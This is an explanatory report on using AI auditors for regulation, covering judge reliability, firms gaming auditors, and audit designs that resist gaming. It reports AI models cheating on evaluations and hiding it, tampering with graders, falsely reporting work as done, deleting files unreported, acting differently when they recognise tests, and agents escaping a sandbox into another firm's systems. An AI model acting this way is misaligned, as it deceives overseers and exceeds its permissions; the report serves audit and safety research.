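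Working out why something went wrong is harder still. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of methods for diagnosing failures in teams of AI agents. The best method for identifying the agent responsible was right 53.5% of the time, but it found the decisive step in only 14.2% of cases. An AI auditor this inaccurate might identify which trading agent a supervisor should investigate, but it usually couldn't identify what the agent had done wrong.

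### Consistent verdicts, inconsistent reasons

Firms would have good grounds to appeal if an auditor gave different verdicts on the same evidence. *The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) found that LLM judges rarely changed their verdicts but often changed their reasons. Shergadwala, who works at the HR software company Workday, tested four judges on text from two simulated HR applications, one of which wrote performance reviews. The judges repeatedly answered the same yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was within its word limit.

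When LLM judges answered the same question repeatedly, more than 99% of their verdicts agreed. But for questions that involved counting, the most common reason appeared in as few as 19% of the runs. In 20 runs, a judge might always say that a review was under 200 words, but its most common word count might appear only four times. A firm could then show that the stated reason was false even though the verdict was right. Consistent verdicts can also be wrong, since a judge may repeat the same mistake. Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for everything that code can check and LLM judges only for questions of meaning.

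An AI system's explanation of its own behaviour is not a good substitute for checking that behaviour. The UK government's AI Security Institute found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that models searched the internet for solutions and probed the evaluation software for answers, then failed to acknowledge that they were cheating. Ren and colleagues accordingly rank an agent's own account as the weakest kind of audit evidence and confirmation from outside sources, such as a broker's records, as the strongest.

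An AI auditor is also an agent with a task to finish, and in the privacy study, the software reported finishing forms that it had left incomplete. The institute's evaluations did not test auditors, but a regulator would be wise to check that its auditor ran the tests it describes.

### Why nine judges can be worth only two

One way to make LLM judges more reliable is to have several of them vote, which works well if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven companies. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human readers had chosen.

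The majority vote of the nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single judge at 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

Kohli calculated how closely each pair of judges' errors matched, on a scale where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they are identical. The average correlation was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as k judges with an average correlation of r:

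k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. A hundred judges with the same correlation would be equivalent to about 2.5, and adding more could never raise the figure above 2.6. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, which lowered the panel's figure to 1.9. Human readers were more independent, and by the same measure ten of them were equivalent to between four and six independent readers.

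For example, suppose 200 deployments break a rule and each AI judge misses 20 of them. Sixteen of those misses are the same for every judge, because none of them detects that kind of breach, and the other four are random. The regulator flags a deployment if any judge reports a breach.

| Number of judges | Breaches missed if all errors were independent | Breaches missed with the shared blind spot |
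|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | about 16 |
| 3 | 0.2 | about 16 |
| 9 | almost none | about 16 |

The second judge helps slightly, and the other seven add almost nothing except more false positives. An auditor without the blind spot would be much more useful. Even if it missed 20% of breaches, twice as many as each judge, pairing it with one judge would cut the number missed from 20 to four. This auditor could be a person, an ordinary program or a very different model.

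Kohli's models are now old, the task was not an audit, and people also disagree about many of the sentences. But the panel was also worth only about two independent judges on a clearer task, where its vote was right 92.7% of the time. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found slightly more independence among ten models that anyone can download, which together were worth about 3.5 judges.

### When the auditor and the audited system share a model

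Shared blind spots are a particular concern when the auditor runs on the same model as the system it checks. If the model doesn't recognise a certain kind of discrimination, a hiring tool built on it may discriminate in that way and the auditor may miss it.

Buying the auditor from a different company may help, but the evidence is mixed. In Kohli's study, two models from the same company had errors only slightly more alike than two from different companies, and each of the three most similar pairs contained models from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports a larger difference. Two models that differed only in the random starting point of their training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

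Models also tend to favour their own work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites research that measured this bias in GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, which preferred text it would have written itself. An auditor might grade answers from its own model too generously, which could give firms that use that model an unfair advantage when firms are compared.

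Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence separately on who controls the auditor, how many components the auditor shares with the audited system, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. So even if a regulator pays for and controls the auditor of a bank's chatbot, the audit could get a poor grade because the auditor and the chatbot run on the same model.

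In one illustrative calculation, a conventional internal audit using a related AI auditor would reveal only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. The calculation assumes that 90% of the auditor's misses come from weaknesses it shares with the audited system, and that the internal team has a 60% chance of reporting a fault. Nobody has measured the 90% figure in real audits, and if the true value is lower, the percentage of faults revealed could be much higher.

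### Running the same tests on every model

Automated testing makes it practical to run the same tests on many systems and repeat them with every new version. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, includes results from 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

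One of the benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the software that scores them. Each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

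The 20 models cheated at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%. The difference between 0.8% and 8.0% could therefore come from just two scenarios, and another set of tests might reverse the order of those two models. The difference between 8.0% and 62.8% would have to come from at least 14 scenarios.

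A regulator could use such results to decide which deployments to examine first. If two hospitals use AI agents to manage patient records, the regulator should probably first visit the one whose agent runs on Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the tracker tests models, not the products firms build with them, and the hospital using Gemini may have added good safeguards. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. This is plausible, but the cheating rates alone don't establish it, and some models behave differently when tested.

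### Flags, findings and clean results

An AI auditor used for screening can be useful even if many of its flags are wrong, but a legal finding has to be right about a particular firm, with reasons that hold up on appeal. The table gives a rough judgement of what current evidence supports.

| Task | Reliable enough for triage? | Reliable enough for a legal finding? |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting an obstacle on a single web page | Yes | Yes, after a person checks the saved page |
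| Counting, or checking the order of events in a log | Yes, with ordinary code | Yes, if the log is complete and a person checks the key entries |
| Noticing missing or contradictory information across many pages | Yes, but it will miss many cases | Only as a lead for an examiner |
| Deciding whether a demand is excessive | Yes, in clear cases | No, a person has to decide |
| Explaining what caused a failure | Only as a rough guide | No |
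| Confirming that a system has no serious faults | No | No |

Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own agent. They recommend using it for triage, with people deciding the borderline cases, and they present its reports as descriptions of websites, not findings that a broker broke the law.

Human auditors also miss a great deal, as the IRS found with its random audits, so an AI auditor doesn't have to be perfect to be worth using. But few studies have given people and software the same audit and checked their results against independently established answers.

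The regulator can check a flag much more easily than a clean result. If the AI auditor reports that a website demands a passport, an examiner can open the saved screenshot and see whether it does. If the auditor reports nothing, the examiner has to repeat the whole audit to find out whether it missed something. In the privacy study, when the agent judged that a dark pattern was absent, it was wrong more than one time in ten, even on the sites it completed. A regulator that used such an agent would still need people to audit a random sample of the sites that passed.

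## What changes when the audited firm has AI as well?

Even if an AI auditor works well on honest records, firms with similar software can practise on a copy of it and search its rules for loopholes, which few taxpayers or banks could do cheaply. Training can also make a firm's AI system good at passing audits, or at recognising them, even if nobody at the firm wants it to.

### Rehearsing against a copy of the auditor

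An AI auditor that reads firms' safety files might run on a model that anybody can rent. A firm whose file should fail could then generate twenty versions of it, audit each with the rented model, and submit one that passes. If each version independently has a 10% chance of passing, the first will usually fail, but a firm with an exact copy of the auditor has an 88% chance of finding at least one among the twenty that passes (1 − 0.9²⁰). At $0.52 a run, the cost of the agent that checked data brokers' websites, the twenty test audits would cost about $10.

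An auditor's consistency, usually a virtue, helps a firm that can test its text on an exact copy of the auditor. LLM judges rarely change their verdict on the same text, so a version that passes the copy should pass the real auditor too.

Rehearsing against an inexact copy of the auditor still helps the firm. The firm may have the right model but not the regulator's instructions, and instructions greatly affected the accuracy of the agent that checked data brokers. If half the versions that pass the firm's copy would also pass the real auditor, rehearsal raises the firm's chance of passing from 10% to about 45%.

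Firms have always prepared for human inspectors, for example by paying consultants to run mock inspections. But they can't practice on the inspector herself, who would become suspicious if she saw twenty versions of the same file. Her colleague might also object to something she would let through. When the auditor is a model that firms can rent, a firm can test many versions of a file on it, and the regulator sees only the final one. Whatever gets past the model once will probably get past it at every other firm.

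Rehearsal has a precedent in Italy, where business owners could try out figures in Gerico, the tax authority's software, before filing their returns. The authority chose to publish Gerico, but a regulator that builds its auditor on a commercial model reveals much of its method without deciding to.

There is no well-documented case yet of a firm rehearsing against a regulator's AI auditor, and few regulators have one. The closest precedent is companies that seem to have adjusted the wording of their filings to suit investors' software. Rehearsal can also do some good, since a firm that learns from a copy of the auditor that its file lacks a complaints procedure may set one up. Another firm may just add a paragraph describing a procedure that doesn't exist, and the two files could look the same.

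### Searching the rules for loopholes

Firms used to need an expensive lawyer or luck to find a loophole. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model would find loopholes just by trying to score well under a set of rules.

The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 came from real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed, such as an American rule on share trading by company insiders. The researchers removed the later amendments to reopen the loopholes. They invented another 20 systems and planted loopholes in them, then made the last 20 by moving those invented systems into fictional worlds.

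The model read the rules and the scoring system and wrote plans for doing well under them. Nobody told it to look for loopholes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash simulated the institution, predicting what each plan would achieve and scoring it. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the model to make high-scoring plans more likely. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule to close it, and the search continued.

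The trained model found 61.25% of the historical loopholes, and 90.85% of the strategies it produced matched one of them. Four other models trained in the same way found between 46% and 52%. The original model, without this training, found 53.75% when sampled for the same number of plans. This last figure may worry regulators most, because any firm can ask a model for many plans.

The models may have read about the historical loopholes, which were public knowledge, so the invented systems are a fairer test of discovery. In those systems, the trained model found about 52% of the planted loopholes, while plain sampling found 44% in the realistic versions and 61% in the fictional ones. It is therefore unclear how much the training adds, but the models don't seem to depend entirely on memory.

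Liu and colleagues tested whether the trained model had learned what Gemini scores highly, as a firm rehearsing against an auditor would, and found that it could not reliably predict which of two plans would score higher. The experiment is therefore better evidence about loopholes than about rehearsal.

Regulators' usual responses did not work well in the simulation. Raising penalties up to twentyfold delayed the first discovery but hardly changed how many loopholes the model eventually found, probably because a plan that follows the wording of a rule avoids the penalty. Closing loopholes one by one also had limited effect. When the researchers ran the search ten times longer on five of the systems, the model kept finding more, and its later plans often followed the wording of the new rules while defeating their purpose. The models' built-in safeguards did little to stop the search.

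An AI auditor might not notice these strategies either. When Liu and colleagues asked the trained model to review its own loopholes, it flagged only 37% of them as exploitative. But a language model also decided which plans would succeed, so nobody knows how many would get past a real regulator or court.

### Rules that software can read

A firm's software can search more easily if the government publishes its rules in a form that computers can apply directly, an approach known as Rules as Code. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulates what firms might learn from such rules. The data are entirely synthetic, and the cost and harm of each strategy are assumed.

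Each simulated market has 80 firms and runs for 240 rounds. The firms choose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to breaking it openly. They learn from experience which strategies work and sometimes copy successful competitors. The law sets a limit on risk, initially 0.58, and He counted the firms whose actual risk was legal but within 0.045 of the limit. The table shows averages over 30 runs, with harm on an arbitrary scale.

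| Rules and enforcement | Share of firms just inside the limit | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|
| Vague rules, never updated | 0.367 | 0.175 |
| Machine-readable rules, never updated | 0.411 | 0.202 |
| Machine-readable rules, updated when problems appear | 0.409 | 0.194 |
| Machine-readable rules with random margins and outcome checks | 0.380 | 0.177 |

Machine-readable rules moved more firms close to the limit and raised harm by about 15%. More precise measurement can make firms appear to cluster at a limit even when their conduct has not changed, so He tracked the regulator's measurements separately from firms' actual conduct. The measured share just inside the limit rose from 0.281 to 0.403, a much larger increase than in the actual share. A real regulator would see only the measured figure and might overestimate how much firms had changed.

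The design in the last row has the same audit budget as the others. It randomly varies the margin that triggers an audit, and it adds outcome checks, which start a review when there are signs of harm even if the firm appears to be within the limit. Most of the benefit came from the outcome checks. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both features, 0.179 without the random margins, and 0.197 without the outcome checks. Even with both, harm was only about as low as under the vague rules.

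He's assumptions produce much of this result. In the model, machine-readable rules improve measurement but also help firms adjust faster and copy one another more. When only measurement improved, the share of firms near the limit was 0.376, compared with 0.413 when everything changed together. The simulation therefore shows that machine-readable rules could encourage gaming if they also speed up firms' learning, but not that they have done so anywhere. The outcome checks also work best when harm is easy to observe, and many AI harms are not.

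### Gaming that nobody intended

Meta's staff wrote down what they wanted Japanese regulators to see. A firm that trains an AI system against a known test may produce a similar result without planning to.

A bank might train its chatbot to tell unhappy customers how to complain. An automated grader passes 70% of the answers that contain the word "complaint" and 50% of those that don't, whether or not they explain the procedure. At first, 40% of the answers contain the word. If each round of training reproduces answers in proportion to how often they pass, the share rises to 48% after one round and about 95% after ten. The chatbot's pass rate goes up, but its customers may be no better informed.

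*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this process with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level equals the covariance between the trait and success, divided by average success. For the chatbot's first round, that is 0.048 / 0.58, or about 8 percentage points. In the paper's test, which used a very simple model and kept the reward the same throughout, traits that happened to go with high reward became more common and those that went with low reward became rarer.

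A model can also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model was following its grader's preferences or those of the company's leaders. They took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave the copies coding tasks that made them choose between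 keeping a promise to their supervisor and finishing the work.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An auditor whose test clearly rewarded honesty might see only the right-hand column and conclude that the late version was the more honest of the two. The left-hand column shows how badly that version could behave when something else was rewarded.

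Companies normally give models safety training before releasing them, so these percentages do not describe a product anyone can buy. The effect also may not be universal. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate it on the open model Olmo 3.

Researchers don't yet know why some training runs produce reward-seeking and others don't. *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, suggests that variety in the training tasks matters. Learning to fix one kind of software bug helps with a few tasks, whereas working out what the grader rewards can help with all of them. The more kinds of task there are, the more often training rewards the general strategy. This assumes that thinking about the grader improves performance and carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. One commenter objected that a model may still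 need the ordinary skill for each task, in which case thinking about the grader would be wasted effort.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, aims to replace such arguments with measurements. It sets out a mathematical framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common. To use it, an auditor would probably need data from the training run, which black-box access does not provide.

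Training a model to pass a test can also improve its behaviour outside the test. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that raised models' scores on public safety benchmarks. The best methods also reduced failures on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, and in long conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI trained models on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness and fairness. These models did better than similar models without the training on more than 80% of over 50 independent benchmarks. A regulator therefore shouldn't assume that training for a test has improved only the test score, but it needs evidence from situations the training did not cover.

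### Systems that recognise an audit

Volkswagen's engineers had to program their cars to recognise an emissions test, but a language model may learn to recognise tests on its own. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this. Each model was shown records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether somebody was going to use the answer or just grade it.

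Each model's score was its AUROC, here the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than the same company's older ones. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may well recognize tests even better.

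These scores measure how well models recognise a test when asked, so they probably overstate how often models notice one unprompted. They also don't measure whether a model that notices a test would act differently. Most of the tests were published benchmarks, which may be easier to recognise than an auditor posing as an ordinary customer.

Some evidence suggests that models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) describes experiments on whether models take covert actions against their instructions. Models could behave better when their written reasoning mentioned that they were being tested, and removing that reasoning could make the covert actions more frequent. Li and colleagues note that a model may instead behave worse in a test because nothing it does there has real consequences.

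Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 10% of the conversations it treats as real and in none of those it treats as tests. It treats 80% of the auditor's conversations and 20% of real conversations as tests.

| | Real customers | Auditor's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Treated as real | 80% | 20% |
| Overall rate of breaches | 8% | 2% |
| Breaches expected in 200 conversations | 16 | 4 |

The audit underestimates the problem by a factor of four, and asking more questions would not help. With 2,000 conversations, the auditor would expect to find about 40 breaches and could be more confident in the wrong answer. This seriously weakens the argument that AI auditors are better because they can run more tests.

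An auditor could check whether a model makes remarks such as "this seems to be a test". *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how a developer compared the rate of such remarks from its model in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar, except in a test of whether users could talk the model out of its safeguards. But the report warns that a model may recognise a test and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between tests and real use. An auditor with black-box access can't examine that activity, and it can't compare tests with real use unless the firm shares its logs.

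Auditors may be unable to stop models from recognising some tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that people probably don't yet give to AI systems, so a well-informed model has good reason to suspect a test. Realistic tests should be easier to write for a hiring tool or a bank's chatbot, because real customers provide plenty of examples to imitate. A regulator can also use Li and colleagues' publicly available software to find out how recognisable its tests are before relying on the results.

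### The auditor has AI too

Regulators can use AI too. An AI auditor can write new questions for every visit, so a firm gains little by memorising the last set. It can test a system in many languages and retest it after every update. Once someone discovers a new trick at one firm, the auditor can look for it in thousands of other deployments within hours.

A regulator can also use a model to search its own rules for loopholes before adopting them. In Liu and colleagues' simulation of American drug-patent law, the model first found a loophole that Congress closed in 2003, then one that the Supreme Court opened to legal challenge in 2013. It then found practices that some lawmakers want to ban but that were still legal in 2026. The model did not find the loopholes in historical order every time, and the researchers warn that human experts would still have to check such findings.

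More tests and faster updates have limits. New questions don't help much if the system recognises them all as tests. In He's simulation, updating the rules when problems appeared reduced harm slightly, from 0.202 to 0.194, but had no reliable effect on how many firms stayed close to the limit. A regulator that learned by trial and error reduced harm further, to 0.183, but changed its rules far more, which would burden honest firms.

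Whether firms or auditors gain more from AI depends partly on how it changes the cost of compliance. In the earlier example, a firm complies if that cost, C, is less than G + qF, where G is the cost of a disguise, q is the chance of detection and F is the fine. Automated researchers have found ways to fix models' safety failures, which suggests that AI can make both compliance and disguise cheaper. The table keeps the fine at 1,000.

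| Situation | Cost of complying | Average cost of disguise | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 50 | Disguise |
| AI cuts C and G by three-quarters | 25 | 5 + 0.03 × 1,000 = 35 | Comply |
| Rehearsal also cuts q to 1% | 25 | 5 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15 | Disguise |
| A better auditor raises q to 5% | 25 | 5 + 0.05 × 1,000 = 55 | Comply |

If AI lowers all costs by the same proportion, honest firms benefit, because the expected fine becomes a larger share of the cost of cheating. That advantage disappears if firms can use AI to make detection much less likely. The chance of detection, q, therefore matters more than the number of tests each side can run.

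Firms have an advantage in the contest over q because, like card fraudsters, they get feedback sooner. A firm that rehearses learns within seconds whether a disguise works on its copy of the auditor, while the regulator may have to wait for customers to complain. Regulators used to learn a good deal from clumsy attempts to deceive them, but firms that can rehearse will make most of these attempts in private.

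## Which audit designs make gaming harder?

Firms can learn a lot by rehearsing audits in private, but only about things they can observe or copy. Most designs that resist gaming therefore make the firm commit to its answers, records or model before it finds out which of them the auditor will check. Others use a measure that is harder to manipulate, or evidence that the firm never handles.

### Hiding the questions

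In the earlier example, a lender tested on 400 loan applications, half from men and half from women, could pass by changing a few answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the minimum number of changed answers is the disparity the lender needs to hide multiplied by the size of the smaller group. With 200 people in each group, hiding a disparity of 0.01, or one percentage point, takes two changed answers. If only 40 of the 400 applicants belong to the smaller group, two changed answers hide five points.

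The auditor can set a trap by including check queries, which are applications whose true result it already knows, perhaps because it submitted them earlier through the lender's public website. If the lender falsifies the answer to any of these, the auditor detects the manipulation. With m falsified answers among n queries and k check queries, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a check query. The table assumes that it never recognises one, so q is 1, and that n is 400.

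| Disparity hidden | Answers falsified | Detection with 20 check queries | Detection with 50 check queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 9.5% | 22% |
| 5 points | 10 | 40% | 72% |
| 20 points | 40 | 88% | 99% |

Check queries catch large lies much better than small ones. They also work less well when the lender can tell which queries are checks. If it recognises half of them, the 40% in the table falls to 22%.

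Godinot and colleagues' main proposal makes a cheating lender falsify more answers by hiding which ones the auditor checks. The auditor and the lender first agree on a large pool of applications, and the lender records its model's answer to every one. The auditor then picks a random sample from the pool and collects those answers by private information retrieval, a cryptographic method of looking something up without revealing what. In the simplest version, the auditor sends one encrypted number for each answer in the pool, a 1 for the answer it wants and a 0 for all the others. The lender multiplies each answer by its encrypted number and adds up the results, which gives the answer the auditor wanted, still encrypted. The lender also has to send a digital fingerprint of its answers beforehand, so it can't change them during the audit.

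The researchers tested this on data from COMPAS, an American tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. In an ordinary audit, a firm would have to falsify 39 of 1,389 answers to hide half of its model's racial disparity. With a hidden sample of the same size from a pool of 2,778, it would have to falsify 156. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rose from 68% to 90%.

The fourfold increase in falsified answers overstates the benefit to the auditor. One doubling comes from the pool being twice as large, which doesn't help the auditor because detection depends on the share of answers that are false. The other comes from the firm not knowing which sample the auditor will draw. To be reasonably sure of passing, it has to remove the whole disparity from the pool and not just half. A firm content with an even chance of passing could falsify about 78 answers and run the same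 risk of detection as in an ordinary audit.

Lookups are fast, taking about a thousandth of a second each in the smallest database tested and about a tenth of a second in a one-gigabyte database, but the firm also has to run its model on the whole pool. The method works poorly when one group is small. In a test on hate-speech data where the smaller group made up 8% of the pool, even 50 check queries caught the manipulation 2.8% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the hidden sample.

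The firm also still sees the pool, so if it can tell those applications from real ones, it can answer the whole pool fairly and keep treating its customers as before. The method also suits a model that gives one answer per application better than a chatbot, because an auditor can't list a conversation's questions in advance when each one depends on the previous reply.

### Hiding the dates and fixing the evidence

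In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a firm reports a figure to an auditor in each of twelve rounds, and the auditor checks four of them. If the auditor publishes the dates of its checks, the firm can report honestly in those four rounds and overstate its figure by 0.05 in the other eight without being caught. If the auditor picks the dates at random and keeps them private, a firm that overstates in every round lasts 1.3 rounds on average before it is caught. A firm that guesses the dates and reports honestly only on those lasts 2.1 rounds.

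In field evidence from Chile, only unpredictable inspections had a detectable effect on illegal fish sales. An auditor that works from records can hide its audit dates with almost no effort. Hiding the dates of live tests is harder because the firm may notice the tests. An auditor can avoid this problem by choosing which reports to check only after the firm has submitted all of them.

Secret dates don't help against a firm that shrinks its sample, the tactic described at the start. The auditor accepts any report within

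1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

of the truth, where p is the reported rate and n is the number of records behind it. For a rate of 50%, the tolerance is 0.031 with 1,000 records and 0.098 with 100, so a misstatement of 0.05 passes in the smaller sample however often the auditor checks.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is a minimum-sample rule, which flags any report based on fewer than 500 records. At 500 records, the tolerance is 0.044, just small enough to catch the misstatement. At the first check in the simulation, the rule caught the firm that had shrunk its sample.

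The 500-record minimum also flags honest firms that are too small to meet it. A credit union that made 300 loans last year can't produce 500 records, so it would face an examination every time. A regulator could let small firms combine several years of records, or require a minimum share of a firm's cases instead of a minimum number. A share is fairer, but the regulator would need to get the total number of cases from a source other than the firm's report.

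In another test, the auditor checked every round once it had seen a suspicious gap. Against a firm that overstated constantly, this halved the amount of unchecked misstatement compared with checking every third round. It did not help against a firm that knew the regular audit dates, because that firm reported honestly on those dates and never aroused suspicion.

Repeated checking can also harm honest firms. Each check in the simulation wrongly flags about 5% of honest but noisy reports, so after four checks nearly one honest firm in five would have had at least one false flag. A stricter standard of proof fixes this, but the auditor then takes longer to catch some dishonest firms. It took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7 to catch a firm that calculated its figure in five ways and reported the best.

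### Scoring the worst version

Some measures are easy to manipulate even when the auditor keeps its plans secret. Suppose software scores every video on a platform from 0 to 1 for harm, and the platform has to keep the average score of the videos it recommends to children at or below 0.20. A video promoting starvation diets might score 0.95 with one caption and 0.15 with another. The platform could lower its average by always using the second caption, without protecting any children.

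To prevent this, Burnat and Davidson (2026) propose a "semantic envelope" in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*. The auditor publishes groups of items that mean the same thing and gives every item the worst score in its group. The diet video then scores 0.95 whatever its caption, so the platform can improve its average only by recommending the video less. Burnat and Davidson prove that no smaller increase in scores would remove the benefit of switching versions, unless the auditor scored some items as less harmful than the software had.

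The envelope also gives the auditor a guarantee. If every harmful item scores at least α, the harmful share of recommendations can't be more than the average score divided by α. In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, every harmful group has a worst score of at least 0.85, so the certified ceiling on the harmful share is 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%. With the original scores, one harmful version scored only 0.10, so the ceiling was 0.20/0.10, or 200%, which is useless because a share can't exceed 100% anyway.

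| How the auditor scores an item | Certified ceiling on harmful share | Harmful share when the platform pursues its own benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Its own score | 200% | 100% |
| Average score in its group | 42% | 15% |
| Worst score in its group | 23.5% | 7% |

Across 500 randomly generated catalogues, the platform's best strategy under the original scores was to recommend only harmful items. Under the envelope, harmful items made up an average of 11.6% of recommendations. The platform's benefit, which might represent viewing time, fell by about 23%, though much of the lost benefit had come from harmful items.

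The ceiling holds for any strategy the platform chooses, but only if the groups are right. If the auditor labels a single harmful item as harmless, the platform can recommend that item to everyone, so it isn't enough for the labels to be right on average. The envelope also fails if the software misses every version of something harmful. For example, if the worst score in a harmful group were 0.05, the ceiling would be 400%. A platform could also create new versions that are not in the published groups.

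An AI auditor could apply the same idea to a chatbot by writing twenty versions of one complaint and failing the chatbot if it handles any of them badly. This would stop a firm from fixing only the most obvious wording, but it would also penalize honest firms. A chatbot that makes a random mistake in 1% of conversations would fail about 18% of these groups. The auditor would have to repeat any version the chatbot failed to see whether the mistake was systematic.

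### Looking inside the model

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs may be unable to tell whether they are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the benefit of deeper access. They trained software auditors for three tasks and varied each auditor's size, how much of the model it could see, and how many queries it could make.

In one task, the firm sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different but similar input. Detection scores ranged from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect detection. Auditors that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or how many queries they made. Seeing the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal calculations added about another 0.11. A firm can easily change a yes to a no, but it is harder to fake all the internal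 steps that would have led to the no. The average with full access was still only about 0.69, and the models were very small.

For measuring bias between two groups, deeper access to the model made little difference, but more queries helped a lot, because the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. A regulator that mainly wants to measure bias could therefore let a firm keep its model secret in exchange for answering many more queries. This works only if the answers are genuine, and an auditor who sees only outputs can't check that.

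The last task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). With 3,000 examples but no view of the models' internals, the auditors scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using 100 examples and 0.98 using 3,000. When auditors with full access and the most data were tested on kinds of lies they had not trained on, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, they did no better than guessing for two of the models, and more training data tended to make their scores slightly worse. A detector like this may work well on familiar kinds of lies but miss new ones, as fraud models do.

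Firms resist deeper access because it can expose trade secrets and private data. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

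In most deployments, no single firm holds all the evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) explains that a business using another company's model typically has the logs, the model's instructions and a record of its actions, but not the model itself. A regulator investigating a bank's chatbot could get the logs from the bank but would have to ask the supplier for the model's internals. This division could be useful, because the supplier may have its own records of the same conversations, and the bank can't edit those.

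### Proving which model took the test

A zero-knowledge proof lets a firm prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. The firm first publishes a commitment, a short digital fingerprint that fits only one model. It can then prove that the model with that fingerprint produced a given result. This prevents substitutions like the one with Llama 4, when Meta submitted one version to a leaderboard and released another.

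*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines such proofs with a strict order of events. The auditor first decides what to measure, such as how a model's performance differs between two groups. The firm then commits to its model, and the auditor chooses the test questions only after that. The firm runs the test and returns the result with a proof. The firm therefore can't tune the model to the questions or switch to another model after seeing them.

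Checking a proof takes less than half a second, but producing one is slow. Proving the main operations in one test of up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, 200 tests would take a little over seven hours on one chip. That is practical for one important deployment, but 10,000 deployments would need about 73,000 hours of computing, and the largest models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

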